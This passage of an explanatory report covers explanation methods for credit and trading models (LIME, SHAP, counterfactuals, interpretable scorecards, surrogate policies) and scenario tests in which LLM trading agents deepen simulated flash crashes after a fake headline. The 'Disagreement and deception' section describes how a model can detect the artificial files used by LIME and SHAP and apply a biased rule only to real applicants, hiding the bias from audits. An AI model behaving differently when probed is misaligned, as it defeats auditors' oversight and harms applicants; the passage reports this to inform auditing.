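LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a decision using a simpler model that is meant to match the original only for files similar to the applicant's. It makes many altered copies of her file and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble her file. The formula multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, and these numbers are the explanation. *Data Governance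 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the formula as sparse, meaning that it uses only a few of the inputs. An analyst can measure how well the formula imitates the model by averaging the squared differences between their predictions for files similar to the applicant's.

The debt example has only four possible files. If the analyst weights them equally, the best-fitting formula gives debt 21 points and the missed payment 15, the same as the Shapley values for the group with neither problem. The two methods agree here because there are only two inputs. But LIME is meant to give more weight to files similar to the applicant's, so suppose the analyst gives her own file a weight of 1, each file with one change a weight of 0.5, and the file with both changes a weight of 0.1. Debt now gets 27.6 points and the missed payment 21.6. This formula predicts an impossible default risk of about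 −11% for an applicant with neither problem, so nobody should use it that far from the file it was fitted to.

The analyst therefore has to decide how much the altered copies can differ from the applicant. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for anyone whose debts are below 40% of income and 30% for anyone above that, and the applicant is at 42%. If every altered copy lies between 41% and 43%, the model gives all of them 30%, and LIME shows that debt has no effect. If the copies range from 30% to 50%, debt looks important. Someone who wants to help the applicant get a loan needs the wider range because it includes the 40% threshold, where the prediction changes.

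LIME also makes its copies at random, so two runs on one applicant can give different answers. Staff can reduce this variation by making more copies or repeating the run, but they still won't know how wide the neighbourhood should be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance for insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers might use complex models only alongside tools such as Shapley values or LIME. The guidance recognises that these tools have limits, and suggests a simpler model if the risk is high or the tools are too weak.

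### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about how the risk divides than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) treated this as an optimisation problem. Their method looks for an altered file x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is the altered file, f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered file, and y′ is the prediction she needs. The first term penalises altered files whose predictions miss y′, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The program raises λ until the prediction for the altered file is close enough to y′.

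Inputs come in different units, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and her co-authors divided each change by how much that input usually varies, measured as the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Suppose an applicant would pass with £3,000 less debt or £9,000 more income. If the typical gap is £6,000 for debt and £12,000 for income, the distances are 0.5 and 0.75, and the program recommends reducing debt. If incomes vary more, with a typical gap of £20,000, the distance for income falls to 0.45 and the program recommends earning more. The applicant's circumstances have not changed, and she may find it far easier to repay £3,000 than to get a £9,000 raise.

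Without further limits, the search can also recommend changes that the applicant can't make. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who is told that the bank would have approved his application had he been 50 or younger. That could help him complain about age discrimination, but he can't change his age. *Actionable recourse* methods restrict the search to changes that a person could make. Age and past events stay fixed, the length of a credit history can only increase, and the program can rule out changes that are too large for the time available.

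Suppose the lender approves anyone with a risk of 10% or less. The applicant with both problems could qualify by clearing her debt, which would bring her risk down to 8%. She can't undo the missed payment, and undoing it would still leave her at 14%. The counterfactual explanation is therefore "clear your debt", even if the lender's SHAP values, calculated against the mixed group, rank the missed payment first. A letter that gave the missed payment as the main reason would be accurate but poor guidance on what to do next.

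A single change in a person's finances can affect several inputs at once. An applicant might clear her credit cards by taking out a personal loan, which would lower one input and raise another. A program that changes only the card balance would overstate her progress. A more accurate program would need information about how one financial decision leads to others, which a model trained to predict default doesn't necessarily contain.

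### A test on 3,000 refused applicants

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and two Stanford professors ran the most detailed public test of these methods in consumer lending. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) examines tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools. The researchers used a credit bureau's records of US consumers from 2009 to 2017 to train four models of increasing complexity. The simplest was a logistic regression, a traditional scoring formula, and the most complex was a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

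The researchers took a random sample of 3,000 credit card applicants for whom one of the models, built from many decision trees, predicted a default risk above 10%. They treated these applicants as refused. Each tool had to identify four inputs that drove each refusal, because US refusal notices typically give up to four reasons. Five companies completed this task, and the researchers ran four open-source tools themselves.

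Nobody knew the true reasons for the predictions, so the researchers checked the four named inputs indirectly. They checked whether the model would also refuse other applicants with similar values for those inputs. They also improved the four inputs in each file and compared the drop in predicted risk with the drop from improving inputs chosen at random or inputs closely correlated with the named ones.

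The tools that passed both checks on both simple and complex models all used a version of SHAP and named the four inputs with the largest positive values, meaning those that raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, worked well on the simple models but poorly on the complex ones. Some tools did no better than random choice. The flaw in ranking by size is that it can put an input that helped the applicant above one that hurt her. For example, if a long credit history lowers her risk by 5 points and a high card balance raises it by 4, the credit history ranks higher.

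The good tools mostly agreed. Where they differed on complex models, it was often because each had picked a different one of several similar inputs, such as payments 30, 60 or 90 days late. Most of the disagreement disappeared once the researchers grouped the related inputs. A refused customer probably doesn't mind which of the three late-payment inputs the lender's software picked, since they all mean she has paid late.

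The tools were much less useful for telling people how to get a loan. In a separate task, companies had to find changes that would lead to approval within 12 months. They received a list of which inputs could change in that time and in which direction, and figures on how much people's records usually changed in a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often failed to overturn the refusal unless the researchers allowed very many changes or impractically large ones. When a model has hundreds of inputs, each one usually has little weight, so improving four of them makes little difference.

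Blattner and Spiess caution that their checks rank the tools against one another and against random choice, but can't confirm that a tool found the inputs that mattered most. The credit bureau also required them to hide some of the inputs' descriptions, so they couldn't test the step in which a lender turns technical inputs into reasons a customer can read. The supporters of FinRegLab's project included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender with an interest in the answer, though the poor results for some commercial tools suggest that its support did not lead the researchers to hide bad news. Blattner and Spiess first published the work in April 2022, so the tools on sale today may be better or worse.

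### Disagreement and deception

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and co-authors interviewed data scientists about conflicting explanations, then compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including one of German credit records. The methods often named different inputs as most important, or ranked the same inputs differently. When shown conflicting explanations, many data scientists chose between them using a rule of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

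This is more consistent with the FinRegLab result than it may seem. SHAP and LIME measure different things, so their explanations should sometimes differ, just as SHAP's own results change with the reference group. Some conflicts found by simply counting matching input names also disappear when related inputs are grouped. The way people resolved the conflicts is worrying, because an analyst who picks her favourite method has no evidence that it describes the model best.

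A lender could also mislead deliberately. Slack and co-authors (2020) showed that someone who controls a model can hide its bias from both LIME and SHAP by exploiting the artificial files these methods rely on. The lender trains a detector to distinguish real applicants' files from artificial ones. The system then applies a biased rule, for example one that depends on the applicant's sex, to files the detector classes as real, and a harmless rule to those it classes as artificial. The explanation is then based mostly on the harmless rule, so it can omit the input that decides real cases.

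*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this "fairwashing" among LIME's weaknesses and notes that SHAP can also be manipulated. Counterfactual explanations are no safer, since Günther and colleagues cite later work in which Slack and others trained models to produce unstable ones. An auditor should therefore not treat a lender's clean SHAP report as proof that its model is fair.

The defence that these methods are for debugging is most convincing here. A developer debugging her own model has no reason to build a detector that fools her. She can also treat an explanation as a lead to check. If SHAP shows that postcode raises the risk for many applicants, she can change the postcode in real files, rerun the model and look at the training data. If the lead is wrong, she loses an afternoon. A customer who has been refused credit can't run these checks and has to take the explanation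 on trust.

### What an attribution can fail to reveal

Even an honest lender faces a mathematical limit. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and co-authors studied methods, including SHAP, that divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline into shares for each input. These methods also require that an input's share for two models added together equal the sum of its shares for each model. The researchers proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, such a method can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the prediction.

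A model with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose two lenders predict default from debt alone. Each predicts 30% for an applicant who owes £20,000, and each has an average prediction of 10% for its reference group. SHAP attributes the 20-point difference to debt in both cases, because debt is the only input. In one lender's model, risk rises steadily with debt, so repaying £1,000 would lower the applicant's predicted risk. The other model has a dip at £20,000, so repaying £1,000 would raise her predicted risk to 33%. She can't tell from the SHAP value which model her lender uses.

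A lender could rule out such dips by building a model in which more debt never lowers the predicted risk. One of the companies in the FinRegLab study supplied a model with such constraints. The theorem applies less strongly to models restricted in this way, although the size of the effect would remain unknown. For other models, Bilodeau and co-authors recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn what happens if the applicant repays £1,000, for example, a lender can reduce the debt figure by that amount and rerun the model.

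### Adding stability checks

Günther and colleagues, from the University of Tübingen and a Hungarian research institute, propose to address these problems by adding an "explanation card" to explanations, on which the lender tells the reader how far an explanation holds and what the reader may conclude from it. The proposal builds on their 2025 result that explanations of a single decision reveal something about a model only if the model is simple enough.

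A 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have received a loan with $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more each year, save it, and apply again at 34. She assumes that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt her chances, and that the advice will still be valid when she is older and earns more. She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. With a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false, and she can't find that out from the explanation.

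The researchers prove that a counterfactual explanation is uninformative, in their technical sense, if it holds only at an isolated point. They also prove that it becomes informative if the lender supplies a range of values within which either the advice still leads to approval or nearby applicants would get the same result from the same change. An informative explanation in this sense can still be useless in practice because the range may be tiny, so the card has to state how large the range is.

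One example uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset, which contains 1,000 loans from the 1970s. According to the card, a refused applicant would be approved after opening a savings account and depositing 100 Deutschmarks, as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant *does not open a checking account*. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job might. The ordinary counterfactual explanation would have left out the warning about the checking account, and an applicant might reasonably open both accounts on the same visit to the bank.

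SHAP values need a different check, because each one generally depends on all of an applicant's inputs, including those it isn't supposed to describe. In the debt example, when an applicant is compared with applicants who have neither problem, a missed payment gets 15 points if she also has high debt and 4 if she has low debt. *Additive* models are an exception, because they add up a separate effect for each input. For such a model, a chart of SHAP values against debt shows exactly how the prediction changes as debt changes.

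Few complex models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly so among similar applicants. To test for this, Günther and colleagues take the 50 closest cases and measure how much each SHAP value varies for reasons other than its own input. They prove that if this leftover variance is at most ε for every input, an additive model can match the real one with an average squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. Suppose the leftover variation is typically a tenth of a percentage point. The typical error is then at most about 1 percentage point with 10 inputs, but with 300 inputs the limit is about 30, which is too high to be useful to a lender whose cut-off is 10%. The real error may be far smaller than this limit, so they also measure it directly by varying one input in each nearby file and plotting the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. When those two lines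 are far apart, the card shows that the reader should not use the SHAP chart to predict the effect of a change.

These checks address much of the complaint about instability, and they show when an explanation fails. They are easiest to run on models like the decision tree in the example, because a tree divides applicants into groups whose boundaries anyone can look up. The checks describe only the current model. If the lender retrains it next year, the savings may no longer get an applicant the loan, even if she has followed the advice.

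### Was the decision wrong?

A refused applicant may still think that she would have repaid the loan, even if the lender's explanation is faithful and stable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) considers a borrower whose lender tells her that her credit history is too short and her debt too high relative to her income. She knows why the lender refused her, but not whether its data were correct or how it treated similar applicants.

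In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to prove that popular explanation methods can't fill this gap. They judge a lender by its own rule. If it refuses everyone whose risk exceeds 10%, a refusal is wrong when the true risk, given the applicant's real details, is 8%. The lender never sees the true risk, only its model's estimate, which is based on details that may contain mistakes.

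They argue that a counterfactual explanation can reveal an error without showing that the applicant's own decision was wrong. Suppose an applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone identical with £200 less debt, and she objects that two such similar people should get the same answer. If she is right, the model must have made a mistake about one of them, but it may be that both should have been refused. Her objection may also be mistaken, because a small difference can justify different decisions. A lender has good reason, for example, to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

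LIME gives even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves the applicant's chances, contrary to common sense. If common sense is right and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model must predict the wrong risk for some file in the neighbourhood, but that error may be too small to change anyone's decision. The researchers prove a similar result for *Anchors*, a method that looks for a few conditions under which the model nearly always reaches the same decision. They have no theorem for SHAP, but they expect the conclusion to extend to other explanation methods.

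*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic view by examining the ways automated decisions go wrong, though it proposes a modified counterfactual explanation to detect more of these failures. A defender could fairly reply that nobody designed SHAP or LIME to check whether a loan would be repaid. The criticism does not show that they misdescribe the model. A model error on a case similar to the applicant's also gives staff a reasonable cause to review the decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it can be a starting point. But most models make errors somewhere, so such an error alone gives the lender little reason to reverse a refusal.

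One of the three kinds of evidence the researchers propose comes from training many equally good models and checking whether they agree about the applicant. Suppose 30 out of 100 would approve her and 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly. This is a good argument for a second look, but slightly weaker than it sounds, because the 30% describes the lender's way of choosing a model before anyone knows which one it chose. If refusal was correct, a model that refused her was right.

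An applicant has a more direct case when her file contains an error. If the lender has recorded a missed payment by another person with the same name, she can show that the record is wrong and that the model would have approved her with the correct one. To do this, she needs to see her data and have the lender rerun the model with the corrected figures. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be allowed a limited number of such tests, and *Beyond Explanation* proposes a similar right to test whether modified inputs change the outcome. Lenders worry that this would expose their models, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that even ordinary counterfactual explanations can teach people how to game a system. Limiting the number of tests would reduce that risk, and an applicant who corrects a false record isn't gaming the system.

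The last kind of evidence is information that the model never had. An applicant with a short credit history might have a signed contract for a well-paid job that starts next month. If the model has no input for future employment, its SHAP values can be accurate and still omit the fact that matters most. Rerunning the model wouldn't help her, so she would have to show the contract to someone at the bank with the authority to overrule the model.

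## Can a simple, readable model replace a complex one?

An employee who can overrule a credit model must decide how much an applicant's new job should count. A scorecard makes this easier because it shows the employee how many points the model gives for employment and whether it has already counted the job. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives this as one of several reasons to use inherently interpretable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. This proposal would make most explanation methods in credit unnecessary if readable models predict well enough.

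### From points to curves

Lenders usually build a scorecard with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of default. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.4. The regression gives each input a weight, and developers convert the weights into round numbers of points. Rudin warns that simple rounding tends to make a card less accurate. RiskSLIM, a program she helped develop, instead searches for the best whole-number points between −10 and 10, with a penalty for every input it uses.

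*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) considers scorecards suitable mostly where each input has a clear effect on the outcome. A card that takes off 30 points per missed payment treats the sixth one like the first, unless developers set separate points for each number. A *generalised additive model* replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, xⱼ is the applicant's value for input j, and fⱼ is the curve for that input. Anyone can plot the curves and read off an applicant's score:

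| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.2 |
| Debt relative to income | 45% | +0.8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | +0.6 |
| Years with employer | 8 | −0.5 |
| Total | | −1.3 |

Log-odds of −1.3 mean a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.3), or 21%. If the lender refuses everyone above 15%, she fails. Without the missed payment, her total would be −1.9 and her risk 13%, so she would pass. If the debt curve is at −0.1 for debts of 25% of income, reducing her debts to that level would cut her risk to 10%. These figures are exact because they come from the model itself. The missed payment adds the same amount to anyone's log-odds, but its effect in percentage points depends on their risk without it. It adds 8 points to her risk, but would add only 1.4 points for someone whose risk was 1.8%.

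An additive model can't represent problems whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the four risks from the earlier debt example are correct, and equal numbers of applicants fall into each group. The second row shows the best-fitting additive model's estimates.

| | Neither problem | Missed payment only | High debt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 4% | 8% | 14% | 40% |
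| Additive model | 2.8% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 38.8% |

A lender with a cut-off of 9% would refuse everyone whose only problem is a missed payment, although their true risk is 8%. A more complex model could approve them. So could an additive model with one extra term for the combination of debt and missed payments, and people can still read that term as a small table. But with 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible trios, and a model that used them all would be unreadable. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on ordinary tables of data, particularly small ones.

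### Forcing risk to rise with missed payments

If few applicants in the training data had missed six payments, and most of those few happened to repay, the learned curve may dip at six. A *monotonic constraint* prevents this by keeping predicted risk from falling as missed payments rise when the rest of the file stays the same.

Lenders can also constrain gradient boosting, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. For example, a constrained program rejects any split that would give applicants with more missed payments a lower risk than those with fewer, but the finished model is still too big to read.

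Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how these constraints affect predictive performance. He trained three boosting programs on five public datasets, with and without constraints, and tuned both versions the same way. His measures included AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for a default, 0 for repayment). The last two columns show how much worse the constrained models did, as a percentage of the unconstrained result, averaged over the three programs.

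| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | AUC loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce predictive performance on large datasets and reduce it most on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. Five datasets are too few to separate the causes, since the Polish data differ from the rest in several ways. Give Me Some Credit had almost as large a share of constrained inputs, but performance on it fell very little. Koklev also suggests that constraints reduce performance when they contradict the real relationship, which is plausible for company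 accounts, where an unusually high profit may come from a one-off sale of assets.

The Polish result also shows the danger of judging models by AUC alone. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. The additive model in the earlier example ranks the four groups correctly, so its AUC is as high as that of a model using the true risks, yet a lender relying on it can still turn away good borrowers. A lender that uses predicted risks to set interest rates or decide how much capital to hold needs the predictions themselves to be accurate.

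### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argued in a 2019 journal article that an explanation added to a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, the firm could use the explanation instead. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a customer can't tell which group she is in. Even an explanation that always predicts the same outcome as the black box may use different inputs. For example, an explanation based on postcode could imitate a model that uses only income and debt, if the three are closely related.

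Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model, which won a prize, and she reports that black boxes performed no better on FICO's data. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) concludes from the same data that credit scoring may not need black boxes, if the data are at all representative.

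Her theoretical argument is that, because a limited set of data often permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, some are probably readable if the models are numerous and varied enough. This is a conjecture about real data, and even if a readable model exists, it may be very hard to find. She accepts that building one can take more computing and expertise, and that vendors who sell predictions could lose their profits if a published scorecard did as well.

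Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. A weaker proposal would only require firms to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. It seems more workable because regulators would not have to decide whether an AUC loss of 0.2% counts as equal accuracy, and each lender would have to produce evidence from its own data.

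### How large is the accuracy gap?

The best argument for complex models is that lenders who rank applicants more accurately can approve more people who will repay. Much of the evidence goes back to a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and co-authors, which compared 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) puts the gain from ensembles, which combine many models, at 3 to 5 AUC points. This means an ensemble would correctly rank three to five more of every 100 pairs made up of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also cites studies in which boosting and other tree ensembles ranked near the top.

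Complex models might help disadvantaged borrowers too. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) found that, on its credit data, some boosted models predicted repayment better than simple linear models and had a lower disparate impact, meaning a smaller difference in outcomes between groups.

A linear model is the weakest of the readable alternatives. The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, is an additive model that learns curves by boosting. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost, a leading boosting program. If that holds for a lender's data, curves account for most of the accuracy gap between linear and complex models, and the lender can model them without a black box. Another option is a hybrid model, such as one that extracts useful combinations of inputs from decision trees and adds them as extra terms to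 a logistic regression.

Recent benchmarks tend to compare complex models with one another. *Price of Monotonicity* and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) both did this. The second tested networks that developers train in advance and then apply to a lender's data without further training. The best of these, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764 for predicting default, against 0.750 for CatBoost, a carefully tuned boosting program. This result does not directly measure how scorecards perform, but a readable model that matched CatBoost would have an average AUC 0.014 below TabPFN-3's.

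The gap between simple and complex models probably matters least where a lender has a few well-prepared inputs, such as income, debt and missed payments. It matters more where hundreds of behavioural variables affect risk in combination, or where a lender handles so many loans that a one-point gain in AUC is worth a lot of money.

### What finance professionals give up for readability

Interviews by Evite and colleagues suggest that accuracy alone doesn't determine the choice of model. Between April and November 2025, they spoke to each participant for 30 to 60 minutes. They asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and then to explain their rankings. They used the rankings only to prompt discussion and ran no statistics on them. Two researchers analysed the transcripts separately, then combined their results.

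Two managers at one bank said that European supervisors do not allow neural networks or complex boosting for decisions. One of them considered accuracy a solved problem because the models the bank could use were stable and predictable. Other participants were willing to give up some accuracy for a usable explanation.

A developer described the opposite choice in an Asian project. His bank used black-box models and unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to its app, to pre-approve credit cards. He said its card business grew by 40%, bringing in about $5 million in transactions. His business colleagues were used to regression weights and couldn't follow SHAP charts, so he had to sort the effects into simple categories for them. The 40% figure is self-reported, and because the bank adopted new data along with the new models, a readable model with the same data might have achieved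 much of the growth.

The sample was mostly European and came partly through the researchers' own contacts. One participant pointed out that a factor might come last only because of how the interviewers presented the options.

### Readable copies of trading agents

A firm can keep its complex model and train a readable one to imitate it. This *surrogate model* learns to predict the complex model's outputs, whether or not they are right. LIME fits a surrogate to cases similar to one applicant's, while other surrogates try to cover every case.

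To turn a trading policy into a decision tree, a developer records what the agent does in many situations and trains the tree to predict those actions. Small mistakes can accumulate, because a wrong trade leaves the tree with a holding the agent would never have had, and for which the tree has no training examples. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a remedy from general reinforcement learning. The tree acts for a while, the original agent supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reached, and the program retrains the tree with these examples added. The tree may still be too large to read, so *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and records the reward after each step. The developer can then see how much reward each simplification loses.

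In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) imitated a trading agent with a linear formula that was meant to copy the decisions that matter most to profit. Suppose the wrong trade costs £1 at each of 99 quiet moments and £1,000 just before a price jump. A copy that is wrong only before the jump agrees with the agent 99% of the time but loses £1,000, while one that is wrong at 50 quiet moments agrees half the time and loses £50. Their method therefore gives weight to each action's *advantage*, which is how much its value exceeds the average value of what the agent would do in that situation.

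Their agent could buy one unit of an asset, sell one short or do nothing. The formula reduced its behaviour to a rule any trader can follow, which is to buy when the quantity others want to buy at the best price exceeds the quantity on offer, and sell when it is smaller. Dispoto and colleagues found the rule's profits satisfactory compared with the agent's, but they had set trading costs to zero, and the rule might lose money once the firm paid fees. They had also found that most of the agent's inputs were important, but the rule uses only two, so it leaves out whatever the agent did with the others. Weighting by advantage won't necessarily restore this, because advantage measures the agent's profit, not the harm a trade does to the market.

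### Who answers for the difference?

Hall's objection applies to a rule like this one. Suppose networks A and B each agree with the rule 98% of the time. Network A departs from it at scattered, quiet moments, while network B departs from it when prices are falling fast, and sells regardless of what the order book shows. The rule and its agreement score are the same for both, so a manager who relied on them could not tell which network she had. Even 99.9% agreement would leave a quarter of a day of disagreement in a 250-day trading year, which is long enough for a crash.

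The same network can also be simplified in several ways. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, note that methods with a random element may not represent the same policy consistently. If order sizes and recent price changes usually move together, one tree may split on order sizes and another on price changes, and both will fit the network's decisions. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) is right to present a tree's path only as the rules the agent *may* have followed.

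Hall holds the manager responsible for the difference between a network and its simplified, readable version. This seems fair, because the manager can usually trade on the simplified version instead. That version then describes exactly what the firm's system does, though the firm gives up any extra profit the network would have made.

One compromise, which Hall described in 2024, is to use deep learning only to find signals for more predictable algorithms. If a network helps researchers discover that order sizes predict the next price move, they can write that relationship as a formula and leave the network out of live trading. The whole trading system is then readable, even if the network used in the research isn't.

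A firm could instead keep using the network to calculate the signal. Suppose the network produces a number between −1 and 1, and a simple algorithm buys £1 million of a bond when the number exceeds 0.5, sells £1 million when it falls below −0.5, and never holds more than £10 million. A manager can state the largest possible position without understanding the network, but she can't explain why today's signal is 0.7. Hall recalled an experiment in which an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda made a network confidently label it a gibbon. He worried that a tiny change in prices could likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The simple algorithm would still make the resulting trades, though it would limit their size.

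## How is a scenario test of a financial AI system built?

A manager who can't explain why a trading network's signal is 0.7 today can still feed it different prices and see how the signal changes. A scenario test does this systematically, so that the tester can trace a change in the system's behaviour to a change in its conditions. Credit models are the easiest to test this way because they usually give the same answer for the same file, and their predictions don't alter the economy in the scenario.

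### A credit model at 12% unemployment

Suppose a lender has two models that predict the default rate on its loans, both trained on data from years when unemployment was between 4% and 8%. One is a tree-based model whose highest split on unemployment is at 7.5%, and it predicts a 6% default rate whenever unemployment is above that. The other is a logistic regression that predicts 6% when unemployment is 7.5% and adds 0.25 to the log-odds of default for each further percentage point. To see what the models predict in a severe recession, a tester raises unemployment to 12% and leaves every other input unchanged.

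The tree-based model still predicts 6%, because 12% is on the same side of its last split as 7.6%. In the logistic model, a 6% default rate means log-odds of ln(0.06/0.94), or −2.75. The extra 4.5 points of unemployment add 4.5 × 0.25 = 1.125, which brings the log-odds to about −1.63 and the default rate to 1/(1 + e^1.63), or 16.4%.

| Unemployment | Tree-based model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
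| 8% | 6% | 6.7% |
| 9% | 6% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 6% | 10.7% |
| 12% | 6% | 16.4% |

At 8%, the highest rate in the training data, the predictions are less than a percentage point apart, so a check against past loans could easily miss the difference. At 12%, if the lender has £200 million of loans and loses half of each one that defaults, the tree-based model predicts a loss of £6 million and the logistic model predicts £16.4 million.

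The test shows that the models make different assumptions, but it doesn't show which model is right. One assumes that defaults stop rising after 7.5%, and the other assumes that the log-odds of default keep rising in a straight line. The training data don't show what happens at 12%. The true default rate could be above 16.4% if house prices collapsed too, or well below it if the government supported borrowers. To choose between the models, the lender would need records from a recession that severe.

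In a real recession, incomes would fall and missed payments would rise as well. The tester learns how each model uses unemployment by changing that input alone. She should change the related inputs too if she wants to estimate the lender's losses, but then she can't tell how much each contributed. So she has to decide what she wants to know before she picks the conditions.

### From a question to a set of runs

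Trading agents are harder to test because they respond to more things and their orders change the market. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied whether agents run by language models could cause or worsen a flash crash, a sudden fall in price that largely reverses within minutes. They counted any fall to at least 5% below an asset's true value as a flash crash, so they could record whether each run produced one.

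The test began by measuring how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model received 108 descriptions of a market, combining nine recent price changes (from −6% to +6%), a headline or no headline, two states of the agent's position and three stocks. The headline was an unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company. The agent had either just bought its 300 shares or already lost 3% on them.

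Every description gave the same kinds of information, including recent prices, the agent's profit or loss and a limit on its holding. The tester has to control all of this, because a model that sells after both a headline and a price fall could be reacting to either. The instructions can also affect the decision. Wang and Saxena repeated part of the test with different bad news and with a prompt that imitated a team of analysts and a risk manager, and found that the headline still caused most sales.

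Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer doesn't show how a model usually responds. *TrustTrade* (2026) reports that trading agents often reached different decisions in identical market conditions. Wang and Saxena asked for three answers to each description. Pooling the three stocks gave them nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and position. That is still a small sample, because a model that sells 20% of the time will give nine answers with no sales about 13% of the time.

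DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Without the headline, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price fell 6% and its position was already losing money. A tester who started with a fresh position and changed only the price could have missed DeepSeek's selling. Changing one condition at a time shows the effect of each, but it helps to test combinations too, because some behaviour appears only when two conditions occur together.

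The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for one asset worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, while other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, using the same 50 sets of random numbers with and without the agents. The table gives the average deepest fall in price for each of three shocks.

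| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Outside sale of 120,000 shares over 10 minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Outside sale of 220,000 shares over 5 minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The column without agents is the baseline. The price fell 9.2% with 400 Luna agents in the market, and it fell as far without them. Without that comparison, a reader might blame the Luna agents for the fall. The DeepSeek agents made the same crash about eight percentage points deeper.

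Some of these results are very uncertain because they rest on so few answers. When Wang and Saxena redrew each set of nine answers at random, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a flash crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The main result varied less because two of the models had sold every time.

The test also varied the market settings one at a time. With 400 DeepSeek agents that all decided every four minutes, the headline caused a crash in every run. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, only 13% of runs crashed. This suggests that the crash depends on orders arriving close together, which the table alone could not have shown.

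### Five sources of scenarios

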